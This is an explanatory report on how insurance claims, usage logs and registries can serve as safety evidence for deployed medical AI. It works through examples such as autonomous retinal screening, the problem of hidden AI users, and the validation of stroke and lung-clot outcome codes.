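# Billing and usage records as safety evidence for deployed AI

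## What billing and usage records are, and what safety evidence must show

Administrative records are made to run a service or get paid for it, rather than for research. A clinic bills an insurer, a car insurer opens a file on each crash it may have to pay for, and a company that runs a chatbot logs each use. When an AI system is part of the service, these records can show who used it and sometimes what happened to those people afterwards, so researchers and regulators have started to search them for signs of harm and benefit. Medicine has the longest experience with this, above all in the United States, where insurers pay doctors and hospitals by standard codes.

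### A bill for an eye scan

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can prevent most of the blindness this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, would cause if they find it early. Suppose an assistant at a primary care clinic photographs both retinas of a patient with type 2 diabetes, and a program analyses the photographs on the spot to determine whether the patient should see a specialist. Such programs are called "autonomous", which means that no physician reads the images at the point of care, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, authorised the first one in 2018.

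The clinic then sends the insurer a claim: a request for payment that lists coded services and diagnoses. For Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, the lines of the form appear in CMS's *Essential Claim Fields* and CMS's *Medicare Billing* (CMS is the agency that runs the programme). For the codes themselves, the insurer Anthem publishes the wording of 92229, Humana lists E11.9 under diabetes without complications, and CGS, a company that processes Medicare claims, gives 11 as the number for an office. The claim would look roughly like this:

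| Line on the claim | Entry | What the line leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications | How long the patient has had diabetes, and the latest blood sugar |
| Date of service | 14 July 2026 | Whether the patient later saw a specialist |
| Place of service | 11, office | The camera, and the training of the person who held it |
| Procedure | 92229, retinal imaging with "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report" | The product, its version, the number of attempts and the result |
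| Diagnosis pointer | Ties the scan to the diabetes code | Why the clinic used a program instead of an eye doctor |
| Charge, units, amount paid | A price, one unit | Whether the scan did the patient any good |
| Provider numbers | The clinician and the clinic | What the clinician did with the report |

CMS tells clinics to enter the procedure code without any narrative description, so there is no free text to fall back on.

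The missing result is the most serious gap. *Eye Exams for Patients with Diabetes* (2026), a notice to clinics from Neighborhood Health Plan of Rhode Island, warns that code 92229 "does not document the retinopathy result". It asks clinics to add a code from another set, which has three codes for exams that found retinopathy and three for exams that did not. The insurer wants these codes because a national quality measure tracks how many of its diabetic members get an eye exam, and the codes save it from having to look through patients' charts. Its rate among Medicaid members (people on the public programme for low incomes) fell from 74.29% to 69.71% in a year. Without some such incentive, the result may never reach the claims file.

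The scan result and the software version are missing from the claim for different reasons. FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance on using health records and claims in drug studies, separates information that somebody meant to collect but didn't from information that nobody meant to collect. The scan result is the first kind, since a code for it exists and the clinic may not have entered it. The software version is the second kind, so reminding clinics won't put it on the claim.

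A claim shows the same billing code, 92229, for a patient the program wrongly cleared as for one it correctly referred to a specialist. How much this matters depends on how often the program errs. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested one such program, AEYE-DS, against a panel of expert readers. Dvey-Aharon works for the program's maker. In the largest study, about 12% of the patients had retinopathy that was more than mild. The program caught 93% of those cases and correctly cleared 91% of the other patients. These are good results, but because most patients did not have the disease at that level, about 40% of the people the program flagged did not have it either. About 1% of the people it cleared did.

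### Codes, logs and registries

A procedure code, such as 92229, identifies a service that somebody performed. Most American procedure codes come from a list called CPT, which CMS credits to the American Medical Association. A diagnosis code, such as E11.9 from the ICD-10 list, identifies the patient's condition.

For many hospital stays, the insurer assigns the whole stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG) and pays one price for that group instead of paying for each service. A hospital that treats a patient for pneumonia receives more for the stay if it also codes a serious complication, so the complication code both records a clinical fact and increases the payment.

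A usage log automatically records a system's use, including the time, the user, the model version and sometimes the content. The eye scan could produce one too. In the AEYE-DS design, software on the clinic's computer sends the photographs to a server, which returns a result on image quality and, if the quality is good enough, on the disease. The operator may need up to six attempts, the last three after eye drops that widen the pupil, and if all six fail the patient gets no result. A log of that traffic could hold nearly everything about the scan itself that the claim lacks, but it would hold nothing about the patient's eyesight two years later. The claims file might at least contain a bill for laser treatment. Much of the practical work in this field is joining records that each lack information the other contains.

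Registries differ from both because they are designed for study. A registry is a database of defined clinical facts on every patient with a given condition, procedure or device. It costs more to keep and covers fewer questions, but a national cancer registry, for example, records tumour stage because researchers asked for it.

### Four statements of rising difficulty

People who cite billing and usage records as safety evidence may mean any of four claims, and the records can be adequate evidence for one but useless for another.

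The easiest thing to show is that people use the system. This needs only a trustworthy sign of exposure, meaning use of the AI system whose effect is in question. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, counted 14,133 uses of billable AI software among 8,272 patients in a claims database with 15,994,063 eligible adults. They add that their study design cannot establish how the software affected those patients.

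Showing that harm occurs among users is harder. The analyst needs an outcome (the harm or benefit to count) and a denominator (the number of uses, people or miles among which the outcomes occurred). Forty cases of vision loss after an AI eye scan would be alarming among 400 patients and perhaps unremarkable among 40,000. The outcome must also appear in the records. As the FDA points out, a claim or health record is created only when a patient has contact with the health system, and Americans often change insurers when they change jobs. The old plan's files do not distinguish a patient who loses sight after switching plans from one who is fine.

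It is harder still to show that the system causes the harm or the benefit. Suppose patients who had the AI scan lose their sight more often than patients whom an eye doctor examined. The clinics that buy the program may be those whose patients have skipped eye exams for years, so their eyes were worse from the start. This is confounding, in which the analyst mistakes the effect of some other difference between users and non-users for an effect of the AI. Screening programs create a second problem. A good one finds retinopathy that nobody had noticed, so recorded retinopathy goes up wherever it works well, and a simple count of diagnoses would make the best program look like the most harmful. The analyst needs to estimate how the same patients would have fared without the AI, and also needs better data. Under FDA's guidance, some wrongly classified patients are acceptable when the aim is to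 spot a warning sign, but researchers should keep such errors to a minimum when they want to measure the size of an effect. The guidance covers drugs, and a separate document covers devices, but the reasoning seems to apply to devices too.

People usually want to hear that the system is safe. No set of records can show that a risk is exactly zero, so a usable safety claim is that the rate of harm is below a stated limit. This limit is easiest to calculate when the records contain no cases. If each user runs a risk *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. With 3,000 users and no recorded harm, an analyst can rule out a risk above about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% level. But this assumes that every case gets a code. If clinics code only half of them, the limit doubles to 1 in 500, and if the analyst doesn't know what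 share they code, the analyst can't state a limit.

Most harms also have a background rate, and ruling out a small increase over it takes many patients. Suppose 1% of diabetic patients suffer some eye complication in a year however the clinic screens them, and a regulator wants to rule out that the AI adds 0.1 percentage points. Even if patients screened with and without the AI show identical rates, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / *n*), which shrinks to 0.1 points only when *n* reaches about 76,000 patients in each group. A large database helps little here if few of the people in it were users. The one that Zhang and colleagues used covers 16 million people, but 10,575 of its 14,133 AI uses were a single service, an analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries. That leaves at most 3,558 eye scans over six years.

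No comparison group is needed if the outcome's total rate among users, from all causes, is below the stated size, because the part the AI causes must then be below it too. This only works where the records include nearly every case.

### Why people turn to these records now

Trials are the usual way to find out whether a medical product helps patients, but most medical AI has no trial to consult. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues checked all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared or approved through 5 December 2025 for registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and follow them forward in time. They could link 34 devices to such a trial, and only three had been evaluated on a patient-centred outcome.

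The team counted a trial as patient-centred if its main endpoint mattered directly to patients, such as death, a stroke, a return to hospital or the ability to carry on daily life. Twenty-eight of the 34 trials instead measured accuracy or another stand-in, and three measured process, such as workflow. The AEYE-DS studies would fall among the accuracy trials, since they compare the program's results with those of expert readers and do not track patients' eyesight. About three-quarters of the 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer, too few to rule out anything but large harms.

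The figure of 34 is probably somewhat low, because the team found trials mainly through links in FDA's summary pages, not all of which were accessible, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. However, their own table classes four of the 34 as retrospective, despite the "prospective" label. They also had no comparison group of non-AI devices, so the count doesn't show that AI devices are tested in trials less often than other medical technology. These limitations don't change the result much, because even if ten times as many devices had trials, three in four would still have none.

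The gap is also unlikely to close by itself. Most AI devices reach the market by a route that requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, which does not require a new trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that makers revise software so often that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. They also cite an earlier analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

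Administrative records already exist, so researchers don't have to recruit patients or wait years for the first data, and a study costs little beyond access and analysis. The records are also very large. *Remote Patient Monitoring Use Among Commercially Insured Adults With Cancer* draws on a commercial claims database with nearly 40 million patients over five years. *Real‐World Treatment of Patients With Sinus Node Dysfunction and Heart Failure* says Medicare's files let researchers follow the same person over time and across providers. In December 2025, FDA made such sources easier to use for device applications by no longer requiring companies to always submit identifiable data on individual patients. The agency named insurance claims databases among the sources this would open up.

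Critics worry about these records because a claim's purpose is to get someone paid. FDA warns in its guidance that a claim may not accurately reflect the patient's disease, that coders differ in how they classify the same facts, and that entries can change while the insurer processes the claim. Claims may also be upcoded, which means they list a more severe condition or a costlier service than the facts support. AI gives this problem a new form because some AI tools now help write the record. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. If a clinic's records show sicker patients after it installs such a tool, the patients may really be sicker, or the tool may have changed what the clinic writes down.

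## Identifying AI use in the records

To count harms among AI users, an analyst first has to find the users. In American claims files, that means searching for procedure codes that clinics bill only when a certain kind of software has run. The count changes with each choice the analyst makes in listing candidate codes, dropping those that also cover services without AI, grouping those that belong to one service, and counting either all submitted claims or only those that insurers paid.

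### Listing the codes

Searching the code book for "artificial intelligence" is not enough, because the American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the CPT codes, does not rely on the term. *CPT Appendix S*, the AMA's guide to wording codes for AI services, deliberately leaves "AI" undefined and sorts software by its output. Assistive software points out relevant data, such as suspicious spots on a mammogram, for the doctor to interpret. Augmentative software computes something new, such as blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, but draws no conclusion. Autonomous software, such as that used in the eye scan billed as 92229, interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself. These examples come from *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022).

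The wording of the codes follows this scheme. AAPC's *Are AI Codes in the 2026 CPT® Code Book?* shows that code 75577, for measuring plaque in the heart's arteries, contains the phrase "augmentative software analysis". In 2022, the AMA's panel changed "automated" to "autonomous" in the eye scan's code.

Analysts therefore look for AI codes in other documents. Zhang, Jin and colleagues, whose count of AI use among commercially insured adults appears above, searched Medicare rulings and reports such as *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2024) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. They found 22 codes for 11 services. Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar (2024), in *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*, counted only machine-learning software that is a medical device in its own right, and found eight codes. In September 2026 the AMA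 counted 43, including 10 that clinics cannot bill until January 2027. An analyst who uses one of these lists also adopts its definition of AI.

The analyst then has to remove codes that modern AI shares with other products, because keeping them would put many people who never had modern AI in the AI group. Frank and colleagues list the ordinary mammogram codes as examples of assistive AI, but clinics bill those codes whether the software is a recent neural network or a program from the 1990s. Continuous glucose monitors also share a code, though only some of them use AI. Removing the mammogram codes, however, takes AI mammogram reading out of the study.

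Grouping codes matters because one service can have several. An MRI analysis of liver tissue has one code for use alongside a diagnostic MRI and another for use without one. Codes also change over time. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, most AI services start with a temporary code and move to a permanent one if the evidence is good enough. The blood-flow analysis got its permanent code in January 2024. The plaque analysis got one in January 2026, according to Cardiovascular Business' *New Category I CPT code issued for AI-enabled coronary plaque analysis software*. An analyst using a 2023 code list would see recorded use of the blood-flow software collapse in January 2024 and might conclude that hospitals had abandoned it.

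Even with a good list, the number of claims can differ from the number of uses. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (Zink, Boone and colleagues, 2024) reports 28,343 bills for the blood-flow analysis between 2018 and 2022, but 15,873 patients who received it. There were 1.8 bills per patient, probably in large part because the hospital and the doctor can each bill for the same test. For safety work, it is usually better to count each patient once per date of service.

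### Submitted claims and paid claims

From 2018 to 2023, radiologists billed Medicare for 83,392 AI services, and Medicare paid for 39,535 of them, or 47%. These figures come from a study by Joshua Liao and colleagues at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, which Morton summarises in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. The team could not tell from the data why Medicare denied claims.

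The share of submitted services that were paid also varied widely. It was 28% in 2018 and 32% in 2023, but the totals imply that it averaged about 78% from 2019 to 2022. Submitted services in 2023 were about 7.6 times their yearly average for those four years, while paid services were about 3 times theirs, so an analyst with only paid claims would miss more than half of the growth.

A denied claim normally means that the software ran but the insurer did not pay. The patient was still exposed, so submitted claims are a better basis for a safety study than paid ones. They need some cleaning, because a clinic may resubmit a denied claim and a few denials may be for services the clinic miscoded. Many research databases do not let researchers choose between submitted and paid claims. Zhang and colleagues describe the services in their commercial data as reimbursed, so denied uses are presumably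 missing from their count of 14,133.

### One heart test dominates the counts

By the middle of 2023, American clinics could bill for 16 AI procedures through 32 codes, nearly all created since 2021. In a commercial database of 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023, the blood-flow analysis and related heart codes accounted for 67,306 claims and the eye scan for 15,097. Only four of the 16 procedures had more than 1,000 claims, and two had none.

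Use has grown since those early years but is still concentrated. The services that Zhang and colleagues counted rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. The blood-flow analysis made up three-quarters of their total and 91% of the AI services that Medicare paid radiologists for. Zink and colleagues describe HeartFlow as the only company providing this analysis in the period they studied. A study of "medical AI" that pools all the AI codes would therefore mostly be a study of one company's test in people with suspected heart disease.

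Within Medicare, the number of hospitals that billed for the test rose from 66 in 2018 to 323 in 2022. Half of the hospitals that ever billed for it did so 30 times or fewer in five years, and the top fifth submitted two-thirds of the claims. This makes it hard to decide which hospitals count as users of the AI. Zink and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter after a single claim, and got similar results when they raised the threshold to ten. The threshold could matter more in a study of harm, because a hospital with one claim treated nearly all its patients without the software.

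Payment rules also affect who appears in the data. Medicare at first paid for the analysis only in hospital outpatient departments and extended payment to physicians in 2022, so some of the later growth may be new billing for tests that doctors already ordered. Zink and colleagues concede that billing is not the same as use but expect the two to move together, because payment gives clinics a reason to bill. That seems right for a test that Medicare usually pays for, but it is less convincing for newer services, because Medicare refused to pay for 68% of radiologists' AI services in 2023.

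The type of insurance may have a similar effect. In the commercial data, 44% of the AI users belonged to preferred provider organisations, which give members a wide choice of doctors, and 12% to health maintenance organisations, which restrict it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more restrictive plans limit access more. Another possible reason is that some of these plans pay clinics a fixed sum per member, so clinics have less reason to itemise each service. The study can't separate these explanations, and only the first would mean a real difference in patients' exposure to AI.

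Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* finds large differences between states in the use of AI-coded care and suggests that clinical trials may explain some of them. Patients in a trial get closer attention than usual, so their results may not carry over to ordinary clinics.

### AI that leaves no code

Most medical AI cannot be identified in billing claims. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (Changaris and Niameh, 2026) notes that outputs such as risk alerts generally match no billing code. Many tools are in this position. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 at least 377 American health systems and providers had tried or adopted 70 generative AI tools.

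A CT scanner may use built-in AI to sharpen images, but the hospital bills for a CT scan as before. Zhang and colleagues warn that their count may miss software inside devices, and software that a hospital installs on its own systems or runs through its electronic records. Hospitals often buy such tools with a licence that covers every patient for a year. The fee appears on an invoice to the hospital, and researchers with claims data don't see that invoice.

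AI use during hospital stays is especially hard to find in billing records because Medicare pays one price for the whole stay, usually with no separate charge for the software. Of the 39,535 AI services that Medicare paid radiologists for, only 901 were for hospital inpatients and 30 were in emergency rooms. Yet these are the settings where doctors use AI to spot strokes and blood clots in the lungs, which can kill quickly if missed. Medicare can grant a temporary add-on payment for a new technology, which makes its use visible in the records for up to three years. Dogra and colleagues report that a stroke-alert program from the company Viz.ai was the first AI to receive this payment, and that Medicare denied it to a program for lung clots because the program did not show a substantial improvement over existing technology. Hospitals can still use a program that was denied the payment, but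 its use is harder to find in the records.

Insurance claims do not capture AI that patients pay for themselves. Some imaging centres offer an AI reading of a mammogram for an extra fee that insurance does not cover. The insurer's records then show only the mammogram, and the woman looks like a non-user. People who pay for extra screening are also likely to be richer and more attentive to their health than average, so misclassifying them could bias a comparison of users with non-users.

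AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the note, have no procedure code. The doctor bills for the visit, and the claim doesn't show that a scribe was used, even though the scribe may have influenced the codes on it. Researchers have to get adoption dates from the clinic or the vendor, or infer them from sources such as press releases.

Even when a billing code exists, as it does for the eye scan, the claim doesn't include the product's name or version. For the blood-flow analysis, the missing name hardly mattered while only one company sold it. Several companies sell the plaque analysis and the eye scan, so a fault in one product would be harder to detect in records that combine its users with everyone else's. If a maker releases a bad update in March and fixes it in June, the claims from April look the same as those from July, and the analyst can only look for a change in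 outcomes around those dates.

General-purpose models will make it even harder to identify AI use from billing records. Dogra and colleagues point out that CPT codes suit fixed tools that do one task, while a single general model might flag a scan as urgent, measure a tumour and write the report. If one code covered all three tasks, researchers could learn little from it about what the patient was exposed to.

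### How hidden users distort a comparison

Suppose an AI tool doubles the risk of a complication, from 1% of patients to 2%. An analyst assumes that every patient without an AI billing code was treated without AI, but doctors used the tool on 30% of these patients and didn't bill for it. The complication rate in this group is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% = 1.3%, and the ratio between the groups falls from 2 to 2 / 1.3, or about 1.54.

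Epidemiologists call this exposure misclassification. In general, if the true ratio is *R* and a share *h* of the comparison group consists of hidden users, the analyst will find a ratio of *R* / (1 + *h*(*R* − 1)). The groups also become harder to tell apart statistically, so the study needs more patients:

| Hidden users in the comparison group | Risk in that group | Ratio the analyst finds | Patients needed, relative to perfect records |
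|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.82 | about 1.3 times |
| 30% | 1.3% | 1.54 | about 2.2 times |
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.33 | about 4.7 times |

Hidden use also makes benefits look smaller, so an AI that halves a risk would seem to reduce it by less than half. A finding of "no difference" from claims data is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the analyst can show that hidden use was low.

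Unrecorded use causes little error while a technology is rare. In the Medicare data, only 2.2% of patients who had the underlying heart scan for diagnosis also had a bill for the blood-flow analysis. Even if an equal number had the analysis without a bill, they would make up about 2% of the comparison group, and a true ratio of 2 would come out as 1.96. AI scribes are already much more common. In the survey that GAO cites, 28% of clinicians used AI for documentation or coding in 2026, close to the 30% in the example. As AI spreads, a method that worked for early products can fail even if the data format stays the same.

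An analyst who knows *h*, the share of the comparison group who are hidden users, can reverse the formula to calculate the true ratio from the measured one. Uncertainty about *h* makes the result uncertain. For example, a measured ratio of 1.54 corresponds to a true ratio of 1.6 if *h* is 10%, and 3.3 if *h* is 50%.

This assumes that hidden users resemble everyone else apart from the AI. If they are mostly in hospitals with very sick patients, the comparison group looks worse still, and a harmful product could appear harmless. If they are mostly healthy people who paid for an extra scan, the comparison group looks better than it should, and the analyst may overestimate the harm instead of getting a result closer to "no difference".

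### Better records of AI use

The easiest remedy is to choose the comparison group carefully. Patients treated before a product went on sale can't be hidden users of it, although their care may have differed in other ways. An analyst can also ask a sample of hospitals what software they run and when they installed it, then check the answers against invoices. A few hundred patients from hospitals with no AI claims would be enough to estimate *h* roughly.

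Better codes would help with some products. Dogra and colleagues suggest modifiers, short additions to an existing code, that would show whether AI detected something on a brain scan or wrote the whole report. The AMA's panel is still designing a new category, provisionally named "Clinically Meaningful Algorithmic Analyses", for services that algorithms perform, according to AMA's *CPT® workgroups and committees*. AMA's *May 2026 summary of panel actions* (2026) lists a rejected proposal for digital Pap tests with algorithmic classification. Even an approved code only helps if clinics use it, and they have little reason to report a tool that nobody pays them for.

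A device identifier on each claim would help show which AI product was used. FDA already requires most medical devices to have one. The first part of the number identifies the maker and model, and the second can include a serial number or software version. The claim for the eye scan has no field for one. Proposals to add identifiers to claims have focused on implants, such as artificial hips, which doctors may need to trace years later. For software, the first part alone would distinguish competing products but miss many updates. Identifiers on claims also wouldn't cover AI that produces no claim.

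The most ambitious proposal is to log every use directly. Noori and colleagues suggest a common format, MedLog, modelled on computer systems' event logs. When a model starts, the hospital's software opens a record with the time, the model and its version, who or what called it, the patient, and the input data. Later messages add the model's internal steps, its output, what happened to the patient, and any feedback from the doctor. Because the software opens the record when the model starts, the log also includes runs that crash.

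The team tried the format at four sites, including an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where it covered a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. The log showed a dangerous pattern in the circulatory scores, which would not have appeared on any bill for the patients' stays. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have found a low score reassuring when it was low only because the model lacked recent data. The model's developers had looked for such an effect before its release and found only a minor one, partly because they had excluded the moments when test results were missing.

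Recording this much detail produces a lot of data. The Bern model recalculated its scores every five minutes and produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, more than 1,000 per patient. A model in New York that predicts missed appointments produced 2.9 million records for 791,319 patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals store pointers to the data instead of copies, keep full details for only a sample of uses, and delete the largest parts early. Sampling is reasonable for tracking average performance, but it may discard the details of a case that went wrong.

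Hospitals also have to protect the logs as they protect medical records, since a log can identify the patient and the doctor. The team warns that an attacker with detailed logs might copy the model or work out whose data it was trained on. Someone must also read the logs and have the authority to act on them. A hospital can start logging on its own, but comparing sites requires the vendors of AI and of electronic records to adopt the same format. The paper's co-authors include employees of Epic Systems, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which may make a shared format easier to achieve.

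A log also omits any model run that doesn't meet its condition for creating a record. At the Vietnamese site, where a model monitored 15 tetanus patients, the system created a record only when the predicted probability of severe disease passed 50%. The 3,406 records can therefore show how often an alert was wrong, but not how often the model failed to raise one when it should have.

For places with little money, Noori and colleagues describe a minimal record of the time, the model and its output. That would be enough to count uses and see when the model version changed. But it leaves out the patient, so nobody could link it to a claims file to learn what happened next. Adding a patient identifier would make that possible and would also create most of the privacy burden.

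## Defining outcomes and correcting for coding errors

After identifying the people who used an AI system, an analyst must count how many were harmed. Claims files don't record software errors such as a missed blood clot, so the analyst writes a rule based on diagnosis codes, such as "a hospital stay with a stroke code within 90 days of the scan", and counts the patients who meet it. Any such rule misses some real cases and includes some false ones. Even a few false cases can distort a comparison between users and non-users more than many missed cases do.

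### Building an outcome from codes

The FDA asks researchers to define each outcome both in medical terms and as a rule for finding it in the data. To write the rule, researchers make several choices, starting with which codes to include.

In *Validation of cardiovascular outcomes and risk factors*, a study of British patient records, only 56% of the strokes the first code list picked out were real new strokes. Much of the error came from four codes for things like monitoring after a stroke or visiting a stroke clinic, which mostly picked up people with an old stroke. Without those codes, 92% of the cases the rule classed as definite were real. But the shorter list missed 48 of the 246 confirmed strokes that the longer one had found, presumably because those patients had no other stroke code.

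A code's accuracy also depends on its source. *Accuracy of identifying incident stroke cases from linked health care data* reports that 79% of people in the UK Biobank research cohort with a stroke code from any source had actually had a stroke. The share was 89% for hospital codes, and 94% when the hospital listed stroke as the main diagnosis. It reached 97% when the hospital and the family doctor had both coded a stroke, but only a third of the cases had both codes.

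Although these figures seem to support a main-diagnosis rule, the rule can miss complications that arise during a stay, because the main diagnosis is the reason for the stay. If a patient comes in for heart surgery and has a stroke on the ward, the hospital records the stroke as a secondary diagnosis. Analysts who study AI on hospital wards will often be looking for this kind of complication.

Analysts also decide how many diagnosis codes a patient needs to count as having the outcome. Doctors sometimes enter a code for a disease they are only testing for, and requiring two codes on different days removes many of these false cases. It also removes patients who die before a second code is entered, so a safety study that uses this rule can miss fatal cases.

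The analyst has to choose how far to look back and how far to look forward. Looking back, they may require a year without a stroke code, so that old strokes don't count as new. A short follow-up period misses slow harms, while a long one includes many strokes unrelated to the AI. A missed lung clot will usually cause harm within days or weeks, but a missed eye disease may take years.

Other entries on the claim can remove false cases while losing few real ones. *Development and Validation of Claims-based Algorithms for Identifying Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19* tested several rules on Japanese claims. A diagnosis code alone found 92.6% of the patients, but only 11.0% of those it flagged were real cases. A rule that also used procedures found 91.9%, and 70.3% of those it flagged were real cases. A Korean rule for second strokes, in *Identification of acute myocardial infarction and stroke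 events*, requires a stroke code and a hospital stay that lasted at least three days or ended in death. It also requires treatment, though a brain scan is enough if stroke is the main diagnosis.

### Checking the codes against patients' charts

To find out how good a rule is, researchers compare it with a better source, usually the patients' full medical charts. Columbo, Daya and colleagues (2024), in *Derivation and Validation of ICD-10 Codes for Identifying Incident Stroke*, had something better still. Two long-running studies had actively looked for strokes among their participants, and experts had adjudicated each one, which means they decided from the full record whether it was a stroke. The team linked these people to their Medicare hospital claims. For the first study, counting only main diagnoses, the published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

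| | Had a stroke | Had no stroke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke code | 90 | 46 | 136 |
| No stroke code | 20 | 5,038 | 5,058 |
| Total | 110 | 5,084 | 5,194 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that have a code, here 90 of 110, or 82%. Specificity is the share of non-cases without a code, here 5,038 of 5,084, or 99.1%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of coded cases that are true, here 90 of 136, or 66%. Even at 99.1% specificity, about a third of the coded strokes are false because, as with the eye scan, most people don't have the condition. The rarer the outcome, the lower the PPV, even if the coders are just as careful.

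Most analysts lack such a cohort, so they review charts. FDA's Sentinel system, which sends safety queries to organisations that hold claims and health records, has done many such reviews. Sentinel Initiative's *Validation of an ICD-10-based Algorithm* describes one for stillbirth. Researchers sampled 169 charts from three American health systems and obtained 110. Two physicians checked these against a standard clinical definition and confirmed 54 stillbirths. The missing third is a weakness because those patients may differ from the rest.

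Reviewing only coded cases gives the PPV but not the sensitivity, because the missed cases are in the second row of the table above and the review fills in only the first. Huang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Predictive Values of ICD-10-CM Diagnostic Codes in Identifying Diabetic Macular Edema*, reviewed 745 patients in Taiwan with a code for this condition, a swelling at the centre of the retina. They acknowledge that they could not measure sensitivity, because every patient they reviewed had the code.

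To measure sensitivity, researchers also have to read the charts of people without the code, few of whom have the condition. In *Validating International Classification of Diseases Code 10th Revision algorithms*, Bikdeli, Khairani and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 570 patients from each of three groups: those with pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) coded as the main diagnosis, those with it coded as a secondary diagnosis, and those with no code for it.

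*Pitfalls of ICD-10 Codes for Identifying Pulmonary Embolism in Electronic Records*, which covers the same patients, reports that the codes identified 99.8% of the clots in this sample. That implies the reviewers found only one or two clots among the uncoded patients. But the uncoded group represented the great majority of the hospitals' patients, so sensitivity fell to 83.2% after the team weighted each group by its real size. Because this estimate depends on one or two charts, a single extra missed clot would have lowered it by several percentage points.

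Chart review is also expensive, and the Sentinel Initiative concedes that it can't be done for every outcome. Duke-Margolis (2020), a health policy centre, reported that FDA had identified outcome validation as a major reason why Sentinel's data sometimes fell short for regulatory decisions. The programme's public catalogue, Sentinel Initiative's *Health Outcomes of Interest*, includes both chart-validated definitions and definitions that researchers had only used in an analysis, so analysts should check which kind they are borrowing. *Trends in the use of validated claims-based algorithms* found that plans for studies of marketed drugs in Japan specified validated definitions much less often for safety questions than for effectiveness questions, though it covered only three effectiveness questions.

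### Strokes, lung clots and eye disease

The conditions that medical AI looks for, such as strokes, lung clots and diabetic eye disease, are natural outcomes to study. In a second large test for lung clots, *Diagnostic accuracy of the international classification of disease "I26" code* (Kline, Wrenn and colleagues, 2025) compared the emergency department's billing codes with 6,448 CT reports. In the table, a PPV marked "about" is calculated from the other published figures.

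| Outcome | Rule | Sensitivity | PPV | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Main diagnosis | 70.7% | about 64% | Columbo and colleagues, second cohort |
| Stroke | Any position | 77.9% | about 61% | Columbo and colleagues, second cohort |
| Lung clot | Main diagnosis | 58.3% | 92.1% | Bikdeli and colleagues |
| Lung clot | Any position | 83.2% | 79.1% | Bikdeli and colleagues |
| Lung clot | Main diagnosis, or secondary plus a code for a scan | 81.6% | 84.7% | Bikdeli and colleagues |
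| Lung clot | Emergency codes after a month | 57.5% | about 89% | Kline and colleagues |
| Macular swelling | Any position | unknown | 26.4% | Huang and colleagues |
| Macular swelling | Code plus drug injection within three months | unknown | 100% | Huang and colleagues |

An analyst can't assume that a figure from this table will hold in another study. Columbo and colleagues developed their stroke codes in one cohort and tested them in another. With codes in any position, sensitivity was 94.5% in the development cohort and 77.9% in the test cohort, although both used Medicare claims. Sensitivity was only 58.1% when *Comparing Claims Data to Stroke and Bleeding* checked claims against a registry of heart-device patients.

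Sensitivity also varied by hospital, ranging from 33% to 75% across the 17 hospitals where Kline and colleagues reviewed more than 100 scans. Part of that spread is chance, because some hospitals had only a handful of clots. But the two lowest figures came from hospitals with 459 and 670 scans, while two others with more than 500 scans each reached about 70%. Timing mattered too, as only 50.9% of the clots had a code within the first week.

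The reference standard can also be wrong. Kline's reviewers first marked 472 scans as showing a clot, and a text-searching program disagreed on 44 of them. The program was right in 31 of those cases. An online form had flipped "no" to "yes" when the reviewer scrolled down.

*Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE* reports shorter stays after a hospital adopted software that moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list. It identified patients with lung clots by diagnosis code, so patients whose clots had no code went into the control group. The share of scanned patients with a coded clot fell from 9.0% (230 of 2,551) in the year before adoption to 6.3% (170 of 2,703) in the year after. Perhaps clots became rarer, or doctors scanned more low-risk patients. Coding may also have changed, since the hospital phased out the older ICD-9 codes during the second year. If coders missed a different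 mix of mild and severe cases each year, the average stay could change even if the software had no effect.

Eye disease is even harder to identify from billing codes. In Taiwan, 516 of the 548 false cases of macular swelling were diagnoses that doctors had entered before they were sure. Counting only patients who had been injected with the standard drug removed every false case in the sample but kept only 55 of the 197 true ones. This rule also misses the harm when an AI screening program wrongly clears a patient, because the swelling then goes untreated.

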